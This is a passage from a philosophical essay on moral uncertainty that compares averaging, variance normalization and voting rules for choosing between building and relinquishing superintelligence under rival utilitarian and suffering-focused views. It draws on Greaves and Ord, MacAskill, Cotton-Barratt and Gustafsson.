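The trouble resembles the two-envelope puzzle. You choose between two sealed envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other. The one you take contains some amount X. The other seems equally likely to contain 2X or X/2, so on average it should contain 1.25X, and you should swap. But the same reasoning would apply if you had taken the other envelope. The mistake is to treat X as one fixed amount, when it is the smaller sum if the other envelope holds 2X and the larger sum if the other holds X/2.

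Averaging moral weights can lead to the same mistake. If we give equal credence to weights of 1 and 100 for suffering relative to happiness, and hold the value of a unit of happiness fixed, a unit of suffering is worth 50.5 units of happiness on average. If we instead hold the value of a unit of suffering fixed, a unit of happiness is worth 0.505 units of suffering on average, so suffering counts only 1.98 times as much as happiness. Both calculations are correct, but their results differ because the average of a ratio is generally not the reciprocal of the average of the inverted ratio.

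The two envelopes problem can be solved when the envelopes contain money, because we can list the possible pairs of sums, give each a probability, and calculate in pounds or dollars. *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay about whether animals with small brains count as much as those with large ones, argues that moral uncertainty has no similar solution, because different moral theories have no common unit of value.

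If only the ratios between differences in a view's values are meaningful, then multiplying all the values by a positive number, or adding a constant to them all, leaves the view unchanged. A person certain of w = 100 would make the same choices with a scale from −100 to +1 as with a scale from −1 to +0.01. The figures −1.40 and −0.014 therefore express the same judgement about building, and the difference between them matters only when we add them to numbers from another view.

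Splitting credence between the scalings looks like a neutral compromise, but it isn't one. The 45% came from holding classical utilitarianism fixed and splitting the suffering-focused view into two versions. We could just as well hold the suffering-focused view fixed, with building at −1.40, and split classical utilitarianism. On the version with the same value for happiness, building is worth +0.58. On the version with the same disvalue for suffering, a unit of either is worth 100, so building is worth 60 − 2 = +58. The average of these is 29.29, and

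29.29 × (1 − c) − 1.40 × c = 0

gives a c* of about 95%. The same even split leads to a threshold of 45% or 95%, depending on which view a person happened to write down first. Someone who wants to use either figure has to explain why the view they held fixed has only one version.

### Grounds for a scaling

Greaves and Ord describe several ways to justify a comparison between theories. One way is to start from judgements that the theories share. For example, someone might be torn between the total view and a view on which only people alive now matter. Both imply that improving an existing person's life is good, and both give the same ratios between improvements of different sizes. It seems natural to give those improvements the same value on both theories, which fixes the scale for everything else.

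In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney defends a modest approach of this kind. Skeptics argue that reasons from theories as different as Kantianism and utilitarianism can't be measured against each other. Tarsney replies by looking for classes of theories with enough principles in common to support a comparison. Classical utilitarianism and a view with w = 100 are hard to compare this way, even though they differ in a single number, because their shared principles support two different comparisons. Both views imply that two hours of torture are twice as bad as one, and that two hours of bliss are twice as good as one. We could match the views on suffering or on happiness, but not on both.

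A person can choose between the two scalings by considering why they have any credence in the suffering-focused view. They might be drawn to the Buddhist and Epicurean thought that pleasure is valuable only as relief from craving. In that case they doubt that happiness is as good as classical utilitarians believe, but still think suffering is as bad as everyone supposes, so the threshold is 98%. They might instead have the intuition that nobody who grasped how bad torture is would accept it for any ordinary amount of bliss. In that case they think suffering may be worse than classical utilitarians believe, but still give happiness its usual value, so the threshold is 29%. Many people find both reasons plausible, and for them the scaling remains open.

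Strict negative utilitarianism can be matched with classical utilitarianism only on suffering, since it gives happiness no value. If both views give suffering the same disvalue, building is worth −0.02 to the strict negative utilitarian, and c* is 0.58 / 0.60, about 97%. Strangely, a view that gives happiness no value then needs 97% credence to prevail, while a view that gives it some value, with w = 100, might need only 29%. This is because strict negative utilitarians needn't think suffering is any worse than other people think it is. But anyone who came to the view because suffering seemed overwhelmingly bad will feel that the calculation misrepresents them.

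MacAskill and colleagues find the same ambiguity in how much animals matter. On a simplified version of ordinary morality, human welfare counts 10,000 times as much as animal welfare. A person who doubts this might think animals count as much as humans do now, or that humans count as little as animals do now. They calculate the value of eating chicken for Harry, who enjoys it:

| Option | Ordinary morality | Equality by raising animals | Equality by lowering humans |
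|---|---|---|---|
| Eat chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Eat vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

On these figures, Harry should eat vegetarian if he has more than about 0.9% credence in the first kind of equality, but he would need about 99% credence in the second kind. This gap is even wider than the one between 29% and 98%. MacAskill and colleagues think both versions are legitimate theories and that a person can have some credence in each. They think how much credence to have in each is largely a question for moral philosophy itself.

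This fits what Greaves and Ord call the universal-scale approach, on which moral value comes in absolute amounts. Two theories can then agree about every ratio and still differ, because everything matters more on one of them. The −1.40 and −0.014 would belong to two competing theories. This answers critics who find comparisons meaningless, but it gives little help to someone making a decision. They have to say how likely each absolute amount is, for classical utilitarianism as well as for its rival, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could bear on that. Greaves and Ord suggest giving very low credence to "hysterical" versions of a theory, on which everything matters a million times more than on the natural version. That removes extreme cases, but neither reading of w = 100 is that extreme.

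It may also matter whether a person is weighing other people's theories or their own intuitions. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi, 2022) contrasts two people who wonder whether to eat fish. Extani can't decide between the theories of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. Even if each philosopher had published a table of values, Extani would have no reason to think they used the same unit. Inti is torn between her own intuitions. She treats going without food she craves as equally bad under each intuition, and uses that badness as the unit for rating her options. If animal suffering is negligible, eating the fish scores 1 and avoiding it scores −1. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, eating scores −6 and avoiding still scores −1. If she gives the two intuitions equal credence, eating averages −2.5 and avoiding averages −1, so she doesn't eat the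 fish.

In the running example, this means a person who merely defers to two philosophers has no good way to choose between 29% and 98%. Someone who wavers between their own intuitions may have one, because if their sense of how good a happy year is stays the same while their sense of how bad torture is shifts, they should hold the value of happiness fixed. Aboodi stipulates that Inti's evidence strongly supports keeping the frustrated craving constant, but a real person may find that none of their intuitions stays quite constant. Our direct knowledge of the value of our own experiences might be a reason to measure a fish's suffering in human terms, but it doesn't help us choose between fixing pleasure and fixing pain, since we know both at first hand.

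Aboodi was responding to Carr (2020), who hopes in *Normative uncertainty without theories* to avoid comparing theories altogether. She proposes that a person spread credence over hypotheses about what the options are worth, whatever the correct theory turns out to be. One hypothesis might be that building is worth −1.40 and another that it is worth +0.58. Aboodi agrees that averaging works once every hypothesis uses the same unit. But someone still has to justify writing −1.40 rather than −0.014, and replacing theories with hypotheses about worth doesn't help with that.

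Skeptics hold that no fact makes one comparison between views correct. Greaves and Ord illustrate this with two populations. Four people with an average wellbeing of 50 have a total of 200, and sixteen people with an average of 25 have a total of 400. With equal credence in the total view and the average view, the larger population comes out ahead by ½ × 200 − ½ × 25 = 87.5. Multiplying all the average view's numbers by a million changes nothing within that view, but it puts the smaller population far ahead.

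If the skeptics are right, expected choiceworthiness doesn't exist for someone torn between these theories, and they need another way to decide. One proposal is to rescale each view by the spread of its values, ignoring its content. Those who reject skepticism but can't choose between the two natural readings can still reach a limited conclusion. In the example, with w = 100, a person builds on either reading if their credence in the suffering-focused view is below 29%, and relinquishes on either if it is above 98%. Most people who feel torn have a credence between these thresholds.

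### Large populations

Greaves and Ord also show that in some cases the choice of scaling hardly matters, because the stakes on one theory keep growing while those on its rivals don't. They compare the total view with the average view, variable-value views on which extra people matter less and less, and person-affecting views that count only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do.

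In the extinction case, people can make the present generation slightly better off by accepting some risk that there will be no later generations. Taking the risk is better by a small, fixed amount on person-affecting views, but refusing it is better on the total view, by an amount that grows with the number of future people. For any fixed scale used to compare the theories, and any credence in the total view above zero, refusing has higher expected choiceworthiness if the future population is large enough. A smaller credence requires a larger population. The same happens in a case about settling other planets, and in one about adding a single person whose life is worth living but below average.

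They use an example to test whether real populations are large enough. Suppose humanity has an expected million years ahead, with seven billion people per century, and the present generation could cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing. Counting each century as one generation, a million years is 10,000 generations, so the expected gain is a tenth of a generation's wellbeing and the loss is a thousandth. The total view therefore favors the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it, and a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to justify it. For settling 100,000 planets, the ratio is about 100 million to one.

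These figures assume that a given improvement in an existing person's life has the same value on both theories. Greaves and Ord say that if the theories are instead rescaled to have similar spreads, the outcome depends on the details and a low credence in the total view may no longer be enough.

In the running example, the common-sense view with a ceiling on value would be the first to be outweighed. On that view relinquishment beat building by 0.22, on a scale where a common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, so the margin is 0.275 of a utopia. Suppose a common-sense utopia has the same value under classical utilitarianism, and a flourishing future is worth a billion of them. Building then wins by about 580 million utopias under classical utilitarianism. Somebody who is 95% sure of the common-sense view and gives the other 5% to classical utilitarianism would have to build, and so would somebody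 who gives classical utilitarianism far less than 5%.

Greaves and Ord accept that some readers will take such results as a reason to reject averaging. They themselves think an honest inquirer probably shouldn't have less than about 1% credence in the total view, because its rivals are so hard to defend. They compare following it to buying insurance on a house that will almost certainly not burn down.

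They qualify this for critical-level views, on which a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some positive level. Each life's value is its wellbeing minus that level, so the stakes on these views also grow with the population. Credences in several critical levels combine into one average level, weighted by credence. For example, 40% credence in the total view, whose critical level is zero, and 10% in a level of 5 have the same effect as 50% credence in a level of 1.

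A critical level acts like a modest extra weight on suffering. Suppose everyone in the flourishing future has a wellbeing of 10, everyone in an equally large bad future has −10, and the level is 2. Each happy life then counts for 8 and each miserable one for −12, which gives suffering a weight of 1.5. Relinquishment would be the better choice in the example only if the level were above about 9.4, nearly the wellbeing of people in the flourishing future. Ordinary uncertainty about critical levels therefore makes little difference here unless lives in the flourishing future are rather mediocre.

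According to Greaves and Ord, a theory can avoid being overpowered by the total view only if it ranks the total view's favored option as worse, by an amount that grows without limit as the population grows. They doubted that any serious theory they had left out would meet this condition. Rozendal replies that asymmetric views do, because they give more weight to creating a miserable life than to creating an equally happy one. In one example, a future has 10^24 units of happiness and half as many of suffering. On the total view, this future is better than extinction by 0.5 × 10^24. On a view that counts happiness for only a tenth as much, it is worse than extinction by 0.4 × 10^24. Both differences grow in proportion to the size of the future.

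The two views disagree whenever a future contains more happiness than suffering, but not enough to outweigh the suffering at the higher weight. Building has a 30 to 1 ratio of happiness to suffering, so the views disagree about it for any weight above 30. If the futures in the example were N times as large, building would be worth 0.58N on classical utilitarianism and −1.40N with w = 100. The N cancels, so c* is still 29%. Greaves and Ord's result therefore doesn't settle what someone uncertain between these two views should do, and the choice of scaling matters as much as before.

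Rozendal leaves out strict and lexical views, partly because extinction is always the best outcome on these views, which most people find implausible. But this is no reason to expect them to be swamped by other views. On strict negative utilitarianism, building is worth −0.02N, and the magnitude of this value also grows without limit as N increases. A view with an upper limit on value but no lower limit can also avoid being swamped if the possible suffering is large enough.

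When populations are large, some views therefore stop affecting the decision, and the others determine it. Consider a person with 60% credence in the common-sense view (with both a ceiling and a floor), 30% in classical utilitarianism and 10% in a suffering-focused view that gives suffering a weight of 100. They give happiness the same value on the last two views. The common-sense view doesn't affect their decision, and the suffering-focused view has a quarter of the remaining credence. This is below the 29% threshold, so they build. If they move two percentage points from classical utilitarianism to the suffering-focused view, its share rises to 30% and they relinquish, even though their credence in the common-sense view is still 60%.

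Rozendal calls averages like these fragile because a little new evidence could change the credences and forecasts they rest on, and a small change can turn an astronomical gain into an astronomical loss. Scientists might discover, for instance, that suffering takes much less energy to produce than happiness. Rozendal still thinks people should use the average because, when so many lives are at stake, even a slight difference between the options is worth acting on.

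## Equalizing the views by variance

Averaging gave no single answer for someone torn between classical utilitarianism and a suffering weight of 100, because the break-even credence, c*, was 29% if both views give happiness the same value but 98% if both give suffering the same disvalue. Variance normalization avoids having to decide what the two views share by rescaling each view so that its values have the same statistical spread over a chosen set of options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively defend it as the best method of this kind.

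### The procedure

1. Choose a set of options and give each one a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Mathematicians call these weights a measure.
2. For each view, calculate the weighted mean of the values it gives to the options. Then calculate the variance, which is the weighted average of the squared distances from that mean, and take its square root to get the standard deviation.
3. Divide all of the view's values by its standard deviation.
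4. Average the rescaled values across the views, using credences as weights, and choose the available option with the highest average.

Statisticians often also subtract the mean, which turns the values into z-scores. Subtracting the mean shifts all of a view's values by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice between options. If a view assigns every option the same value, its standard deviation is zero and step 3 is impossible. The method then leaves the view's values unchanged, since equal values can't affect the choice.

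Multiplying all of a view's values by 100 also multiplies their standard deviation by 100, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. Building superintelligence was worth −1.40 on one reading of w = 100 and −0.014 on the other, but after step 3 both readings give the same value. A person using this method doesn't have to choose between the readings, but still has to choose the set of options and the weights.

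### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose a "principle of equal say", under which two views should have equal influence on a person's decisions if the person has equal credence in them. In one of their examples, if we match total and average utilitarianism on worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines almost every real decision about population, even for a person who thinks average utilitarianism much more likely. If we match them on worlds with 10^100 inhabitants, average utilitarianism determines almost all of them.

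The philosopher Ted Lockhart had already proposed a simpler way to equalize views, by giving them all the same range between the best and worst options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this because of cases like Sophie's. She has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. On the absolutist view, nearly every act is either permissible or as wrong as an act can be, so a lie is at the bottom of the range. Equal ranges therefore make this lie as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony. Sophie would have to tell the truth even if her credence in the ban were 0.000001%. Variance normalization reduces the problem, because a view whose options fall into two distant clusters has a large standard deviation relative to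 its range, and dividing by that standard deviation brings the clusters closer together.

They also give two general arguments for variance. The first is geometric. We can plot each view as a point, with the value of building on one axis and the value of relinquishment on the other. Classical utilitarianism is at (0.58, 0), and the view with w = 100 is at (−1.40, 0) if happiness has the same value on both views. Views on the diagonal line value the two options equally and have no influence on the choice, so we can measure a view's influence by its distance from that line. These two views are 0.41 and 0.99 away from it. With any number of equally weighted options, the distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so views have equal influence in this sense when their standard deviations are equal.

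This argument relies on ordinary straight-line distance. Using only the largest difference along any one axis would equalize ranges instead, and adding up the differences along all the axes would equalize the average distance from the median option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice, though it has the mathematical advantage of treating all directions alike.

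The second argument borrows the idea of voting power. Suppose we add a tiny amount of credence to one view and ask how much better the resulting decision is likely to be by that view's standards. The chance that the extra credence reverses the ranking of two options is proportional to the difference in value between them on that view. If the ranking reverses, the gain on that view equals that difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the squared difference. The average squared difference between pairs of options is twice the variance, so equal expected gains require equal variances. Someone who cares only about the chance of changing the decision would instead equalize the average absolute difference between options.

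Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance because it is the only statistic that both arguments support. But the second proof assumes we don't know which other views a person has credence in, and it concerns influence averaged over many possible decisions. A view can have equal influence on average and still hardly affect a particular decision, such as whether to build superintelligence.

### The example with w = 100

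The simplest set contains only building and relinquishment, with equal weights. Classical utilitarianism values them at 0.58 and 0. The mean is 0.29, and both options are 0.29 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.29. The view with w = 100 values them at −1.40 and 0, which gives a mean of −0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.70. Dividing gives the rescaled value of building:

- Classical utilitarianism: 0.58 / 0.29 = +2
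- w = 100: −1.40 / 0.70 = −2

Relinquishment still has a value of 0. If c is the credence in the suffering-focused view, the average value of building is 2 × (1 − c) − 2 × c, which is zero when c is 50%.

Any weight above 30 gives the same threshold, because two equally weighted options are always one standard deviation from their mean. A person with w = 31 values building at −0.02 and barely prefers relinquishment, but their view counts as much as that of someone with w = 1,000. Someone with w = 30 has no preference, so their view has no influence. With only two options, the method ignores how strongly each view favors its choice and picks the option more likely to be right.

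We can instead calculate the spread over outcomes, by treating each outcome as an option that would bring it about for certain. Suppose flourishing, extinction and astronomical suffering each have a weight of one third:

- Classical utilitarianism has values of 1, 0 and −1. The mean is 0, the variance is (1² + 0² + 1²) / 3 = 0.667, and the standard deviation is 0.816.
- The view with w = 100 has values of 1, 0 and −100. The mean is −33, the variance is (34² + 33² + 67²) / 3 = 2,244.7, and the standard deviation is 47.4.

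The rescaled value of building is 0.58 / 0.816 = +0.710 on classical utilitarianism and −1.40 / 47.4 = −0.0295 on the view with w = 100. Relinquishment is still worth 0. Building therefore averages 0.710 × (1 − c) − 0.0295 × c, which falls to 0 at c* = 0.710 / (0.710 + 0.0295), or about 96%.

A third possibility is to weight the outcomes by their probabilities under building, which are 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. The means are then the familiar values of building, 0.58 and −1.40, and the variance is the average squared value minus the square of the mean:

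- Classical utilitarianism: the average squared value is 0.60 + 0.02 = 0.62, the variance is 0.62 − 0.58² = 0.2836, and the standard deviation is 0.533.
- w = 100: the average squared value is 0.60 + 0.02 × 100² = 200.6, the variance is 200.6 − 1.40² = 198.64, and the standard deviation is 14.1.

Building is now worth 0.58 / 0.533 = +1.09 on classical utilitarianism and −1.40 / 14.1 = −0.099 on the view with w = 100. So c* is 1.09 / (1.09 + 0.099), or about 92%.

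The suffering-focused view has so little influence in the last two calculations because one outcome is vastly worse than the others on that view. With equal weights, that outcome accounts for almost all of the standard deviation of 47.4, and step 3 divides all the view's values by 47.4. The gap between flourishing and extinction shrinks to 1 / 47.4 = 0.021, and the gap between extinction and astronomical suffering becomes 100 / 47.4 = 2.1. On classical utilitarianism, both gaps are 1 / 0.816 = 1.22. So after rescaling, astronomical suffering is about 1.7 times as bad on the suffering-focused view as on classical utilitarianism, and flourishing is about a fifty-eighth as good. This is close to the reading on which both views agree about suffering, which is why 96% is close to 98%.

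On this scale the suffering-focused view would strongly influence a choice between certain astronomical suffering and anything else, but the actual choice changes the probability of astronomical suffering by only two percentage points. If building carried a 10% risk of it, with the chance of flourishing still at 60%, c* would fall to about 76% with equal weights and 71% with weights equal to the new probabilities. If the variance were calculated over the two options alone, c* would still be 50%.

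A higher suffering weight makes surprisingly little difference:

| Suffering weight, w | c*, two options | c*, three outcomes weighted equally | c*, three outcomes weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 99% | 97% |
| 100 | 50% | 96% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 95% | 89% |

Raising w makes building worse, but it increases the standard deviation almost as fast, so c* never falls below about 94% with equal weights, or 88% with probability weights, however high w goes. Those limits are also the thresholds for strict negative utilitarianism, which values the three outcomes at 0, 0 and −1. But when both views gave happiness the same value, a weight of 1,000 brought c* down to 2.9%. Lexical views don't assign the finite values needed to calculate a standard deviation, so a person would have to replace them with a milder view before using the method.

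The choice of statistic matters much less here than the choice of the set of outcomes. Over the three equally weighted outcomes, equalizing ranges gives a c* of 95%. Two other proposals, which equalize the distance from the mean to the best outcome or to the worst, give 93% and 97% respectively. All of these are close to the threshold that equalizing variance gives for the same three outcomes.

The method makes a bigger difference to the common-sense view, which classical utilitarianism outweighed under ordinary averaging. Including this view requires adding relinquishment as a fourth outcome, because the view values it at 0.80 and extinction at 0. With the four outcomes weighted equally, the common-sense values are 1, 0.8, 0 and −1, and their standard deviation is 0.787. Building scores 0.22 / 0.787 = 0.28 lower than relinquishment. On classical utilitarianism the values are 1, 0, 0 and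 −1, the standard deviation is 0.707, and building scores 0.58 / 0.707 = 0.82 higher. Someone divided between the two views would relinquish if they had more than about 75% credence in the common-sense view, so a person who was 95% sure of it would no longer have to build.

### Three scalings compared

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply several scalings to a choice between a safe future and an ambitious one. They suppose a person splits their credence equally among three utilitarian views. One has no limit on value in either direction, another has both a ceiling and a floor, and the last has a ceiling but no floor.

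| Outcome | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Their safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. Their upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. We can check their verdicts by treating a near-best future as the best feasible one and dystopia as the worst.

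Under the first scaling, the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. The numbers in the table are already scaled this way, so we can average them directly. The safety-focused option is worth 0.05, 0.77 and 0.77 on the three views, an average of 0.53. The upside-focused option is worth 0.60, 0.60 and −999.3, an average of about −333, because the loss on the view with no floor far outweighs the gains on the other two. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that this scaling strongly favors safety and makes the upside-focused option far worse than extinction.

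Under variance normalization, they find the two options about equally attractive compared with extinction, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead. They calculate the spread over a fixed prior distribution of outcomes, and the narrow lead depends on that distribution. If we instead weight the four outcomes in the table equally, the standard deviations are about 0.71, 0.79 and 4,330, and the upside-focused option leads with 0.46 to the safety-focused one's 0.35. In both versions, dividing by its large standard deviation stops the view with no floor from dominating the result.

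The third scaling matches the views in pairs, using judgements that both views in a pair share. The view with no limits and the view with only a ceiling seem to agree about how bad suffering is, since both count it without limit. The two views with a ceiling seem to agree about the value of getting from zero to that ceiling. Making the first pair agree requires multiplying the values of the view with no limits by 10,000, so that its worst future is also at −10,000 and its best at +10,000. The upside-focused option is then worth 6,000 on that view and averages about 1,667 across the views, compared with 167 for the safety-focused option. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that the upside-focused option looks far more attractive under this scaling.

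They find the first scaling implausible because it depends on the size of the reachable universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe within humanity's reach is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this scaling, the discovery would have cut the influence that the view with no limits has on decisions of a known size to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. The calculation over three outcomes with w = 100 has a similar defect. If the flourishing and suffering futures turned out to be a billion times larger, the standard deviations would grow a billionfold, and saving one life on Earth would count for a billionth as much as before. Using a prior distribution of outcomes that doesn't change with such discoveries avoids this, but someone has to supply the distribution.

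The safety-focused option differs from relinquishment because it includes a chance of a near-best future, which relinquishment may rule out, and gives a 90% chance of a world far better than today's. The upside-focused option differs from building because it carries five times as much risk of the worst outcome as building does in the running example, and about half the risk of extinction. The verdicts therefore don't transfer directly to relinquishment and building, but the sensitivity to scaling does. If we keep the three views, assume that relinquishment leads to common-sense utopia, and use the running probabilities for building, relinquishment leads by about 67 with the first scaling. Building leads by 0.16 with variance normalization over the four equally weighted outcomes, and by about 1,870 with pairwise scaling. Each scaling has its own units, so only the direction of the lead is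 comparable.

Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no strong conclusion about which scaling is right, but they note that under both variance and pairwise scaling, more is at stake between extinction and the best feasible future on the view with no limits than on the other two views. Someone who shares their preference for these two methods therefore has some reason to give large futures more influence than the first scaling would.

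### Which options belong in the set

The same beliefs and the same method produce thresholds of 50%, 92% and 96%. Using only the available options, which philosophers call the narrow version, also means that adding an irrelevant option can change the verdict. Suppose a reckless developer offers a second way to build, with a 50% chance of flourishing, a 30% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of astronomical suffering. Its value is 0.50 − 0.20 = +0.30 under classical utilitarianism and 0.50 − 20 = −19.50 under the view with w = 100. It ranks below ordinary building under both views, so nobody who is unsure which of the two is right would choose it.

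Adding the reckless offer to the set of options still changes the result. Over the three options, the standard deviation is 0.237 for classical utilitarianism and 8.88 for the suffering-focused view with w = 100. Ordinary building is therefore worth 0.58 / 0.237 = +2.45 on the first view and −1.40 / 8.88 = −0.158 on the second, so c* rises from 50% to about 94%. A person with 70% credence in the suffering-focused view would relinquish before hearing the reckless offer and build after hearing it, although they would never accept the offer.

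For reasons like these, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a broad version, which normalizes over all the choices a person might ever face. They prove that narrow methods can produce cyclic preferences. With only two options, narrow variance normalization follows whichever side has more credence. If three equally likely views rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of the credence favors A over B, B over C, and C over A. The broad version avoids such cycles because it uses one scale for every choice.

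The weights in the broad version come from a "fundamental prior", the credences a person had over possible options before learning anything about the world. These don't change with experience, so neither does the scale. But nobody can look up such a prior, and we would also need to know roughly where building superintelligence falls among all possible options on each view. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that people will often have very little idea, but reply that they are describing what makes a decision correct, and that finding a usable rule is a separate task. This is fair in theory, but it leaves a person who wants to make this decision without a number. The 92% and 96% come from sets that were easy to write down, not from the broad version.

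MacAskill and colleagues, who include two of the three philosophers behind the method, instead tentatively prefer the narrow version, mainly because people can use it. They accept that adding or removing an option nobody chooses can change the verdict, and say they aren't sure how serious an objection that is. In elections, such a rule gives voters a reason to misstate their preferences, but MacAskill and colleagues point out that moral theories aren't agents and can't lie about how they rank the options.

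The method can also depend on how finely a person divides the options. MacAskill and colleagues describe two theories that value four options at 18, 16, 6 and 0, and at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Each has a variance of 54. If the decision-maker counts two morally equivalent versions of the last option separately, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. The second theory then loses influence because of a distinction that doesn't matter on either theory. Their solution is to have the two versions share the original option's weight of a quarter, which keeps both variances at 54.

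Stuart Armstrong, who worked with the method's inventors, describes a related problem in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. He applies normalization to complete policies, which specify what to do in every situation. Suppose the documents in one situation could be printed in blue or black ink, and the color makes no difference on any view. A policy can now specify a different action for each color. If the two colors are equally likely and we weight all combinations equally, good and bad choices partly cancel out, and the variance from that situation falls by half. A view whose stakes lie mostly in that situation then gains influence over other views, because we divide by a smaller spread. Equalizing ranges avoids this, because the values of the best and worst policies don't change. Armstrong concludes that equal ranges, though simplistic, have the best formal properties. But Sophie's case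 still counts against equal ranges, so both methods produce some odd results.

Weights may not solve the problem of duplicates either. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) distinguishes splitting an option into versions from adding another option with the same value. If a second reckless developer made the same offer as the first, that would add an option, and there would be no existing weight to divide between the two offers. In the example, this would raise c* only from 94% to 95% if all four options had equal weights, but Gustafsson thinks duplicates shouldn't affect the verdict at all. His objection applies to the narrow version, even with prior weights. The broad version avoids it because its set of options doesn't change when somebody makes a new offer.

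### When one view really has more at stake

One can also object to giving the views equal influence because more is at stake on some views than on others. Unlike a person, a theory can't be treated unfairly, so it is hard to see why fairness should limit its influence. If torture is as bad as some suffering-focused people believe, dividing their values by 47.4 might discard their most important insight.

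Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that the method might serve three purposes. It might show how the views really compare, though the co-authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on that. It might instead be a deliberate correction, for people who think the real comparison would let unlikely views with enormous stakes determine every decision. Or it might be a way to decide when there is no real comparison. The complaint fails in this third case, because if two views have no common unit, neither can have more at stake than the other.

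The broad version also lets stakes vary from one decision to another. A choice about whether to lie can matter a great deal to a Kantian and very little to a utilitarian, as long as their values have equal spreads across all decisions combined. The narrow version removes that difference, which is why w = 31 and w = 1,000 had the same influence in the two-option calculation.

MacAskill and colleagues recommend equalizing variance only for theories that can't be compared, and ordinary averaging for the rest. Their example of two theories that seem impossible to compare is utilitarianism, under which every gain in wellbeing counts equally, and prioritarianism, under which gains count more for people who are worse off. We could describe prioritarians as caring more than utilitarians about the badly off, or less about the well off, and we can't determine from either theory which description is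 right.

If we set the exchange rate between the two theories by matching them on the value of saving a life, the rate depends on whose life we choose. Suppose a utilitarian values a life at its length in years and a prioritarian values it at the square root of its length. Saving a 16-year-old who will live another nine years is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. Saving a 64-year-old for another nine years is still worth 9 to the utilitarian, but only √73 − √64, or about 0.5, to the prioritarian.

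There is more hope of settling the dispute over w = 100, because each of the two readings gives a single exchange rate, whichever lives we use. MacAskill and colleagues advise anyone with grounds for choosing one reading to average without rescaling. Variance normalization suits someone who has looked for such grounds and concluded that there is no fact to find. It does not help someone who is merely undecided to choose between the readings.

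### A plan that is worse on every view

Gustafsson argues that the narrow version can lead a person to follow a plan even though every view they take seriously ranks another available plan above it. Suppose someone gives two views 50% credence each and is about to read a new argument that will raise one of them to 60%, but they don't yet know which. Afterwards they will choose between a compromise, worth 4 on both views, and a one-sided option, worth 5 on the view the argument supported and 1 on the other.

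Only two options are available each time, so variance normalization favors the view with more credence, and the person will reject the compromise whichever way the argument goes. If the first view is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument supports it, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that view. Always accepting the compromise would be worth 4. The same calculation applies to the second view, so variance normalization leads the person to reject a compromise that is better on both views.

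This calculation never compares one view's units with another's, so denying that such comparisons are possible is no objection to it. It assumes, rather strangely, that the new argument also determines which options a person will face. Gustafsson removes this assumption in a longer version, where a separate chance event determines the options. With the same shift in credence, the recommended plan is worth 5.3 on each view, and always compromising is worth 6.

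The problem could arise for a country that had given up superintelligence. It would have to keep renewing the decision while philosophical opinion shifted and new options appeared. If it recalculated the scale each time from the options then available, it could repeatedly reject compromises that would have been better on every view over the whole period.

One response is to make a plan at the start and stick to it. Variance normalization favors the compromise when it is applied to complete plans. Gustafsson objects that sticking to the plan requires people to ignore what they later learn about morality and gives one past moment special authority over all others. It also makes what a person should do now depend on options they can no longer choose.

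The broad version gives a better response, because a person who uses it never changes the scale. Gustafsson himself shows that someone who averages across views at fixed exchange rates can't end up with a plan that every view ranks below an available alternative. He objects instead that the broad version takes its exchange rates from the fundamental prior. He finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do today depends on the credences they started life with, and he considers the prior an unmotivated addition that the theory needs to work.

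MacAskill and colleagues published their defense of the narrow version before Gustafsson's argument appeared, but they did discuss the older worry that a person with circular preferences could be led to pay for a series of exchanges and end up with something worse than they started with. They cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues that such a person can avoid the trap. Gustafsson thinks a little reasoning backwards from the last exchange defeats Ahmed's reply. Even if Ahmed is right, his reply was designed for circular preferences, which the person who keeps rejecting the compromise doesn't have.

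Gustafsson ends up closer to ordinary averaging than to any method that avoids comparisons. He thinks the exchange rates between moral views are probably arbitrary, but that averaging may still be the best approach available as long as a person keeps the rates fixed. On that advice, someone attracted to variance normalization should calculate the scale once, from a set of options they are prepared to defend, and keep using it when the options they face change.

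## Letting the views vote or bargain

Averaging a person's moral views requires a common scale, which variance normalization has to construct. A person can avoid needing one by acting on the view they find most likely, or by imagining that representatives of each view vote or bargain over what to do.

### Following the favorite view

The simplest rule is to follow the view with the highest credence. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to handling moral uncertainty, objects that doubt makes no difference under this rule. Ben, for example, would build superintelligence whether he had 51% credence in classical utilitarianism or 100%.

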